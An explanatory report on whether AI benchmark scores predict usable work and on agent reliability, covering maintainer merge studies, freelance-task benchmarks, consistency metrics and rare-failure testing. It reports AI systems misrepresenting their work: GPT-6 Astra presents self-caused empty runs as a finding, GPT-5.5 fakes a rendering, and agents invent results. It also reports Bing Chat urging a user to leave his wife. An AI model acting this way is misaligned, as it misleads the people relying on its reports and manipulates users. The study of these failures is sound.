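*Criterion validity* is the degree to which a test score agrees with an independent measure of the outcome that matters, which psychologists call the criterion. A university can check the criterion validity of its entrance exam by comparing students' exam marks with their later grades.

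Test scores can agree with later results in order or in level. If an entrance exam ranks students in the same order as their later grades, a university can use it to choose between applicants, even if the marks don't predict anyone's actual grade. Similarly, someone choosing between two AI systems only needs to know which is better. But a manager who wants to know how much of a system's work people will have to redo needs scores that predict the actual amount.

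For one system, let *p* be the share of its work that passes the test, *a* the share of passing work that people would accept, and *b* the share of failing work that they would accept. The usable share is then

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

A benchmark gives only *p*. People who take a score of 60% to mean that the system can do 60% of such jobs are assuming that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.

### Asking the maintainers

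Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project's code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, used this decision as the criterion for judging AI-written changes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks. It recruited two maintainers from the machine learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Going by METR's counts for each model, 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests.

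The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted it or asked for more work and gave a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. Two of METR's decisions favoured the AI systems. It removed leftover debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write any.

A maintainer may also reject good work. To measure how often this happens, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written changes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated them as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A model with a merge rate of 34% therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning that the maintainers accepted its work half as often as they accepted the human-written changes.

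Averaged over the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of all attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So they rejected around 60% of the passing changes. After the adjustment, that share is a little over 40%, which METR describes as roughly half.

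The adjusted figure is less certain than the unadjusted one. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for such work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the share of passing changes that are really unacceptable would be between just under 30% and just over 50%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. If they accept one bad change in ten, the share of passing changes that are good falls from 58% to (0.395 − 0.1) / (0.68 − 0.1), or about 51%.

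METR also assumed that the maintainers would reject everything that failed the tests. In a review of 31 failing changes, covering 27 tasks, the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. At that rate, failing changes would add less than two percentage points to the merge rate, though OpenAI's audit of faulty tests in the same benchmark suggests that the tests reject valid work more often than that.

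Some of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. This is a requirement gap, because the benchmark doesn't require code that people can read and maintain. Other rejected changes broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the reported problem, and better tests could have caught these failures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for such functional errors.

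The reasons differed between models. The maintainers accepted far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. They accepted hardly any more from the next model, Claude Opus 4. It failed the tests less often, but many of the additional changes that passed had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was much worse than that of Anthropic's models.

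Merge rates were below pass rates in all three projects, by 18 percentage points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the large difference there may come from the project's standards or from that reviewer's strictness. METR checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw more solutions to the same problem, and found no sign of either.

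METR also used both sets of decisions to estimate each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a person when the model succeeds at it half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact ratio is unreliable because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but a difference this large is a concern for anyone who uses time horizons to forecast the effects of AI.

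The agents had one attempt at each task and never saw the maintainers' comments. Human programmers usually get comments, revise the change and resubmit it, as presumably happened with most of the 47 human changes. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't produce mergeable work, and thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the quality problems.

### How much repair a rejected change needs

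A rejected draft can still save time if checking and repairing it is faster than doing the job from scratch. METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller predecessor of the maintainer study, estimates how much repair is needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR compared *algorithmic scoring*, which uses tests those programmers had written, with *holistic scoring*, in which a person judges whether the project could merge the work as it stands.

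The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, 4 of which had passed, and judged that none was mergeable. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't do its main job correctly. The attempts that failed the tests had similar problems with documentation and formatting, so passing was a poor guide to either, at least in this tiny sample.

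METR estimated that the passing attempts needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. Although the holistic score was zero, this estimate suggests that the agent had done a good part of the work. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the people making them were not the projects' maintainers. Programmers may also save less time than the estimates suggest, because the tasks came from an earlier METR trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down.

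Both projects are large and have strict rules about documentation and tests. Someone who needs a script to rename a folder of photographs doesn't care about documentation or tests, and might have been happy with every change that worked. A merge rate therefore measures how useful the work is to one kind of user.

### Work for a paying client

Programs can run tests on code but not on a logo or a floor plan, so a benchmark for this kind of work has to rely on people's judgement. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including jewellery design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's instructions and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether "a reasonable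 client" would accept it as at least as good.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of its projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 45.6% of the failures involved amateurish work and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early. Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

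Better models explain only part of the rise. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 on a project, while in July the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other new models. The July agents also had a critic, a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision until it approved the work or the money ran out.

Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but at launch nearly every project failed, and two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how consistently evaluators would judge an agent that succeeds on 40% of the projects. The standard also combines two questions: whether a client would accept the work, and whether it is as good as the freelancer's. A client might accept a slightly worse logo that costs a tenth as much, but the evaluators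 have to reject it.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the evaluators with an AI judge, which opens both versions and decides whether a client would accept the agent's work. The developers adjusted the judge until it accepted work from four earlier systems about as often as the human evaluators had, which was 3.3% of the time. They then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
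|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order). So its scores could help someone choose a model, but they would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know how much of the work was usable.

Such a judge can miss flaws like the one in a GPT-5.5 project. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied a crude, misshapen model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. The judge would have to open the 3D file in the right software and inspect the model to notice this, and the Center for AI Safety points out that current agents are still bad at using such software.

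Results also depend on how complete the task description is. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts the Remote Labor Index with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks in which raters preferred the leading model's work to a professional's in 47% of cases. GDPval's tasks come with detailed instructions, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects come with less detail. But even those projects are more self-contained than most jobs, because they exclude work that requires talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that high scores on such tasks would not mean that AI could take over whole professions.

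### Work for an employer, and research

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested AI systems on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards it applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

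In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This is worse than an experiment that crashes, because a reader who trusted the write-up would believe something false.

None of the six models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the standard for employees. However, Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, from the evaluation, and now partly automates it because Fable 5.1 usually gets the charts right first time. If evaluators remove tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will tend to make AI look unready even while it takes over more of the work.

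The best judges of a research answer may be people who have worked on the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may be unusually hard on a rival answer to their own question. Still, the result suggests that agents can run an experiment successfully without producing usable research.

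### Whether an organisation gets more done

A company can accept a lot of AI-written code without finishing many more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

One explanation is that much of the extra code is unusable or needs a lot of repair. Another is that coding is only part of the work. Suppose that coding takes a share *c* of the time needed for a release, that AI makes coding *s* times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases then rises by a factor of

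1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*).

A 180% increase in coding speed means *s* is 2.8. If coding was 36% of the work, the formula gives 1 / (0.64 + 0.13), or about 1.3, which is a 30% increase in releases. So the result could be the same even if all the AI-written code were usable. Activity is not quite the same as speed, and programmers may also put more into each release, so the two percentages can't show which explanation is right.

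Some organisations may gain much more. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, TheZvi relays a METR estimate that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. Anthropic is not a typical company, since it builds the models and can use them before anyone else.

### Evidence that would settle it

The gap between how much work passes and how much is usable may be shrinking. The newest model METR tested was about a year old by autumn 2026, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in roughly that time. In METR's own data, merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, which would mean the gap is widening, but this result is weak and depends on which models METR includes.

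Many rejections could also be unimportant if the agent can easily revise its work. Fixing a change might take one short comment and a few minutes of the maintainer's time, but if the agent needs five rounds of detailed comments, the maintainer might as well have written the code. The merge rate for first drafts doesn't distinguish between these cases.

METR suggests comparing how long AI agents and people take to produce a finished change. Such a study could give current models and human programmers the same new tasks and send all the first drafts to maintainers, who would comment on each one until they were willing to merge it or gave up. The researchers would record the minutes maintainers spent on each change, including abandoned ones, and compare the total with the time needed to do the work without AI. Several maintainers should judge the same drafts independently, because METR's human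 baseline measures how often maintainers reject good work but not how often they disagree with each other.

The researchers should also follow the merged changes for some months, since a maintainer can accept code that later breaks. To study a whole company, they could randomly choose which teams get the AI tools, then count the features customers use and the repairs needed after release.

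## Stability across runs, wordings and conditions

Suppose a shop tries two AI assistants on the same 100 refund requests, and each gets 50 right. When the shop repeats the test several times, the steady assistant gets the same 50 right every time. The erratic assistant has an even chance on every request, so it still gets about 50 right, but which ones it gets right changes from run to run. If the steady assistant's failures have something in common, such as gift cards, the shop can send those requests to a clerk and leave the rest to the assistant. The shop can't do this with the erratic assistant, which may fail on any request, and a customer it refuses on Monday may get the money by asking again on Tuesday.

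A tester can measure this difference by running every task several times. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the system succeeds on a task. *Outcome consistency* is the mean over all tasks of

(2*p* − 1)².

A task adds 1 to the sum if the system always solves it or never solves it, and 0 if the system solves it half the time. The steady assistant scores 1, and the erratic assistant scores 0 if the tester knows *p* exactly. With only five runs per task, the erratic assistant scores about 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and some tasks come out four to one or five to nothing by chance. If the true consistency is *C*, five runs give a measured consistency of about *C* + (1 − *C*)/5, so a reported 0.6 corresponds to a true consistency of roughly 0.5.

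A high score doesn't always mean the system works well, because a system that fails every time also scores 1. The score also depends on the average success rate. A system with a 20% chance of success on every task scores 0.36, although its successes are just as random as the erratic assistant's. Comparisons are therefore fairest between systems with similar average success rates.

### At least one success, or nothing but successes

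Two other measures cover *k* attempts at a task. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that they all do. Researchers use pass@k for code, where tests can identify an attempt that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where every attempt affects somebody.

If *k* attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed (pass^k) is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, and the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A system that succeeds 90% of the time then has about a 43% chance (0.9<sup>8</sup>) of succeeding eight times in a row.

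This calculation goes wrong if someone applies it to an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. The steady assistant's pass^8 and pass@8 are both 50%, while the erratic assistant's are 0.4% and 99.6%. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate both measures for each task separately and then average them. If a system succeeds in *c* of *n* runs, the estimates for that task are

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

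where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For example, with four successes in five runs, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

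Current models differ a lot in this respect. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each model 20 times on 507 tasks in simulated businesses, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. As in τ-bench, an agent fails if the company's final records lack a required change or contain an extra one.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
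|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score, but Astra succeeded every time on nearly half the tasks and Kimi-K3 on fewer than a fifth. Outcome consistency, calculated from the spread of results between tasks, is about 0.86 for Astra and 0.51 for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 5 leads Astra by eight points on average but by less than one point when only tasks solved in all 20 runs are counted, so nearly all of its lead comes from tasks that it solves only some of the time.

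*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. Qwen3.8-27B always solved about 11% of the business tasks, sometimes solved about 78% and never solved the remaining 10.6%. Developers can use this breakdown to decide what to work on. If a system sometimes solves a task, it has the necessary ability but needs to become more consistent. If it never does, it may lack the ability, or the task may be faulty.

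Some failures are very consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analysis tasks. 11 of the 13 agents never succeeded on all three attempts at any task labelled "divert", and the failures recurred from one attempt to the next. Retrying does little to fix such failures.

### Where the variation comes from

Much of the variation is deliberate, because the software around a language model usually draws the next token at random, according to the network's probabilities. A setting called the *temperature*, *T*, controls how random the draw is. If the network gives token *i* a score of *z<sub>i</sub>*, the token's probability is proportional to

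e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*</sup>.

At a low temperature, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token, and at zero the software always picks that token. A different token early in an answer can change everything that follows.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, can change the order. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the last digits may decide which one the model outputs.

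An agent's environment also varies. A web page may change between two runs, or a simulated customer, played by a language model, may word a question differently.

Sensitivity to wording is a separate problem from randomness. A shop's refund system could give the same output every time it receives the same message, yet approve "I want my money back" and refuse "please refund this" from two customers with the same complaint. Repeating identical messages would not reveal this inconsistency, so testers have to vary the wording as well as repeat the runs.

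### Measuring reliability as a whole

Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability that engineers use in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and adapted them to AI agents. They split these into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
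| | Order of actions | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy remains when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much remains when data formats and tool names change |
| | Wording | How much remains when the instructions change wording |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
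| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both at once: 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. GPT-4o wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos and missing words. In one test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, such as a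 timeout or a server error. Another test changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

**Consistency.** Agents often failed on tasks that they had solved in another run. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists outcome consistency scores from 0.52 to 0.72 for 12 agents. Adjusted for having only five runs, the range is about 0.40 to 0.65. The agents chose a similar mix of actions each time but varied the order more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Weak models may also score well because they fail so regularly. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers all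 15 agents, the least accurate agent has a 16.7% success rate but the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

Figures from the preprint of this study exaggerate the inconsistency because the original formula gave a consistency score of zero to any task whose runs didn't all agree. The formula was corrected after four readers noticed the mistake.

Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording affected some of them much more. The tracker's wording scores run from 0.76 to 0.96, with 0.76 meaning an agent kept about three quarters of its accuracy. The losses were greater on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline agent in τ-bench can take only a few kinds of action, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question may search for the wrong thing and build on what it finds.

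The fault test may have been too easy, since it would be surprising if agents coped better with broken tools than with a casual tone. In the published pseudocode, the software around the tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If 20% of calls fail at first, only about 2% (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent as failures. By contrast, in the business tasks of Li and colleagues, agents didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup in about 80% of the failed runs, averaged across models.

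The rewording test also has flaws. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. A casual version mentions France and asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Because the score can't exceed 1, it wouldn't show any improvement from this help.

**Calibration and discrimination.** An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. An agent that always states 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues measure by pairing each success with each failure and calculating the fraction of pairs in which the success had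 the higher confidence. Assigning confidence at random would score about 0.5.

Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models are worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which results to trust, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The most accurate agent in the tracker succeeds 80% of the time but has a discrimination of 0.54, so a shop could not use its confidence to decide which refunds a clerk should review.

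On safety, newer models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and severe violations were rare. The overall reliability score is the mean of the other three dimensions, because averaging in safety would hide the rare failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and disastrously the other 1%.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of new models brought only a small gain in overall reliability, while accuracy rose steadily. How small the gain looks depends partly on the scale. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an overall reliability of 0.69, so even a perfect agent could score only 0.31 more. The top agent scores 0.87, which covers more than half of that range. The scale does not explain the results on GAIA, where, according to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

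The researchers acknowledge several limitations. The study used only two benchmarks, which cover few of the tasks that agents get in practice, and a single harness for each. A language model judged the safety violations, and other people might reasonably choose different metrics. Testing at temperature zero may also make agents look steadier than they would be at the setting that gives the best accuracy. The study also included only 26 airline tasks and predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

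### Longer tasks

Long tasks give a system more chances to go wrong. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and any mistake ruins the result, it will complete a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

METR's time horizons show how much shorter tasks have to be for a model to succeed more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, so a user who wants four successes in five, instead of one in two, has to choose tasks less than a tenth as long. METR fits a logistic curve to these results, and the curve through these two points would put the 90% horizon at about 7 minutes.

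The ranking of models can also depend on the success rate used to define the time horizon. METR announced that Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon it had published, but that the model's 80% horizon was shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes (quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*).

Accumulating mistakes can't fully explain the difference between the two horizons. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes. It was actually 27 minutes, which suggests that Opus 4.5 failed some short tasks and solved some long ones, so difficulty must depend on more than length. The horizons also come from averages over many tasks, so, as Khanal and colleagues point out, a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks doesn't show whether a model would solve the same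 tasks again.

The exact figures are out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expanded set of 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. The original set had too few long tasks for METR to put a reliable upper limit on Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

Khanal and colleagues studied the effect of task length with 396 tasks that take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 runs. In software engineering, the average score, with credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, so length alone doesn't cause the decline in software engineering. The longest programming tasks, such as moving a program to a new version of Python, are probably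 also harder at each step.

The same study looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making sensible progress and starts to contradict itself, invent results or repeat the same calls. Up to 19% of runs met the study's criterion, with the highest rates among the strongest models, which tried more ambitious plans. To detect a meltdown, the researchers take the agent's last five steps, find the share *q<sub>i</sub>* of its calls that went to each tool, and calculate the entropy

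*H* = −Σ *q<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>*.

Entropy is high when an agent spreads its calls over many tools, and a sudden rise to a high level counts as a meltdown. But an agent stuck calling one tool has an entropy of zero, so this criterion misses one of the behaviours it is meant to detect. It may also count as a meltdown a case where the agent has good reason to use several tools in quick succession. The 19% is therefore a rough indication at best.

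A harness that let agents store notes about earlier steps didn't improve any of the ten models' scores on long tasks, and it lowered some of them.

The best-known case of failure in long conversations is Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. It insisted on invented facts, became hostile, and in one published exchange tried to persuade a user to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Rabanser and colleagues treat the case as evidence that small instabilities grow during a session. It shows that tests that use only short chats can miss serious failures, but one product from 2023 can't show how often current systems deteriorate.

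### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models mostly repeat the same mistakes or make different ones each time. Statisticians split a system's expected error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the system's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks B when the right answer is A has only bias. If a model's answers vary among A, B and C, some of its error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of the total error.

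A reliable system can have high error-incoherence, because the measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. For a task that ends in success or failure, with success probability *p*, the expected squared error is 1 − *p*, the bias² is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so variance makes up a share *p* of the error. A system that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has an error-incoherence of 0.95, and one that never succeeds has 0.

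The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers then compared answers to the same question. They split the answers to each science question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had clearly higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. They found the same pattern in programming when they split the attempts by number of actions.

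Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic, but on the hardest questions they were as scattered as the smaller models' errors or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks will tend to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

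That forecast goes well beyond the evidence. The study used models from 2025 and tasks with a clear right answer, and it didn't test why errors are more scattered when models reason for longer. The researchers also believe that the training goals for these tasks were sound. If developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, because a capable model would reliably do what it was rewarded for.

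Intermittent errors are harder to find than systematic ones. If a system always makes a mistake on a certain input, the mistake will show up the first time someone tries that input, but a mistake it makes in one run out of a hundred will probably not appear in five runs.

Combining several answers can reduce the scatter. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over groups of *E* attempts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E* and the bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but it is often impractical for agents that take actions, because actions such as paying a refund can't be averaged after they are done.

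### When variation does no harm

Rabanser and colleagues give developers a reason to consider consistency as well as accuracy. They accept that a perfectly accurate system would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do.

Unpredictable failures matter less when someone checks the work. An erratic coding assistant is a nuisance, but a programmer who reviews its suggestions can reject the bad ones. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to that programmer but unacceptable if it runs unattended.

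With a good checker, erratic behaviour can be an advantage. If checking an attempt takes five minutes and doing the job by hand takes an hour, a system with a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt needs two attempts on average, so the user spends about ten minutes per task. A system that always solves the same half of the tasks leaves the user to do the other half by hand, however often it tries. Pass@k is the right measure here, and Qwen3.8-27B's 89.4% matters more than its 10.9%.

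This works only if the checker can recognise a good result and failed attempts have no lasting effects. Recognising a good result is easy for a formal proof but harder for a research report. Most of the tasks Li and colleagues tested don't meet the second condition, because the agent has already changed the booking or the insurance claim by the time anyone can check it.

Creative work often calls for variation. A brainstorming tool that suggests the same ten names every time is not much use, and its developers may raise the temperature to get more variety. Rabanser and colleagues therefore advise people who use their metrics to weight them to suit the application or leave some out. But even a brainstorming tool needs some consistency, such as always using the right language and leaving out names that a competitor already uses.

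## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Repeating a test makes intermittent mistakes easier to catch, but a rare enough mistake can be missed in any number of runs. Passing every run puts an upper limit on how often a failure happens, but it can't show that the failure never happens.

### The rule of three

Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles 100 test requests without paying a refund that isn't owed. Let *p* be its chance of failing on one request. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An assistant with a 10% failure rate would have only a 1-in-38,000 chance of passing all 100, so the shop can rule out a rate that high. With a 1% failure rate, the chance is 37%, so the assistant could still be failing that often.

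Statisticians usually draw the line where a clean record would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

This value of *p* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 100 tests with no failures, it is 2.95%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*.

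The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound.

The rule can also be used in reverse to find how many failure-free tests are needed to show that a failure rate is below a target. The last column of the table shows how many failures each target would allow in a service that handles a billion conversations a week.

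| Target failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

So three million clean tests are still compatible with nearly a thousand failures a week. To rule out more than one failure a week, the developer would need as many clean tests as the service has conversations in three weeks.

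A single failure among the tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to 6.3/*n*. A system that meets the target can therefore easily fail the test. One that fails once in two million conversations fails half as often as a one-in-a-million target allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing three million tests without a failure. To have a 95% chance, a system would have to fail at most about once in 58 million conversations.

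If the developers retrain the system after a failure, the test count starts again from zero. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly recommend retesting any affected parts after changes to prompts, tools or policies, because evidence from one configuration may not hold for the next.

### Failures the grader misses

The rule assumes that somebody notices every failure. With millions of tests, the grader has to be a program or another AI model, and it will miss some. If it catches a share *s* of the failures, a test shows a failure with probability *sp* instead of *p*, and the bound becomes about

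3/(*sn*).

If a grader catches half of all failures, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes six million tests with no detected failures. If the grader catches only a tenth, the number rises to 30 million. If the grader always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can establish how rare that kind is.

The developer also has to measure *s*, usually by giving the grader some known failures. Even if the grader catches 20 out of 20, by the same reasoning as before it could be missing up to 14% of such failures. Known failures may also be easier to recognise than the rest, because somebody has already spotted them.

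False alarms matter too. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand will produce about 3,000 false alarms in three million tests, and people have to read them all before anyone can say that the system passed every test.

### Tests that are too alike, or unlike real use

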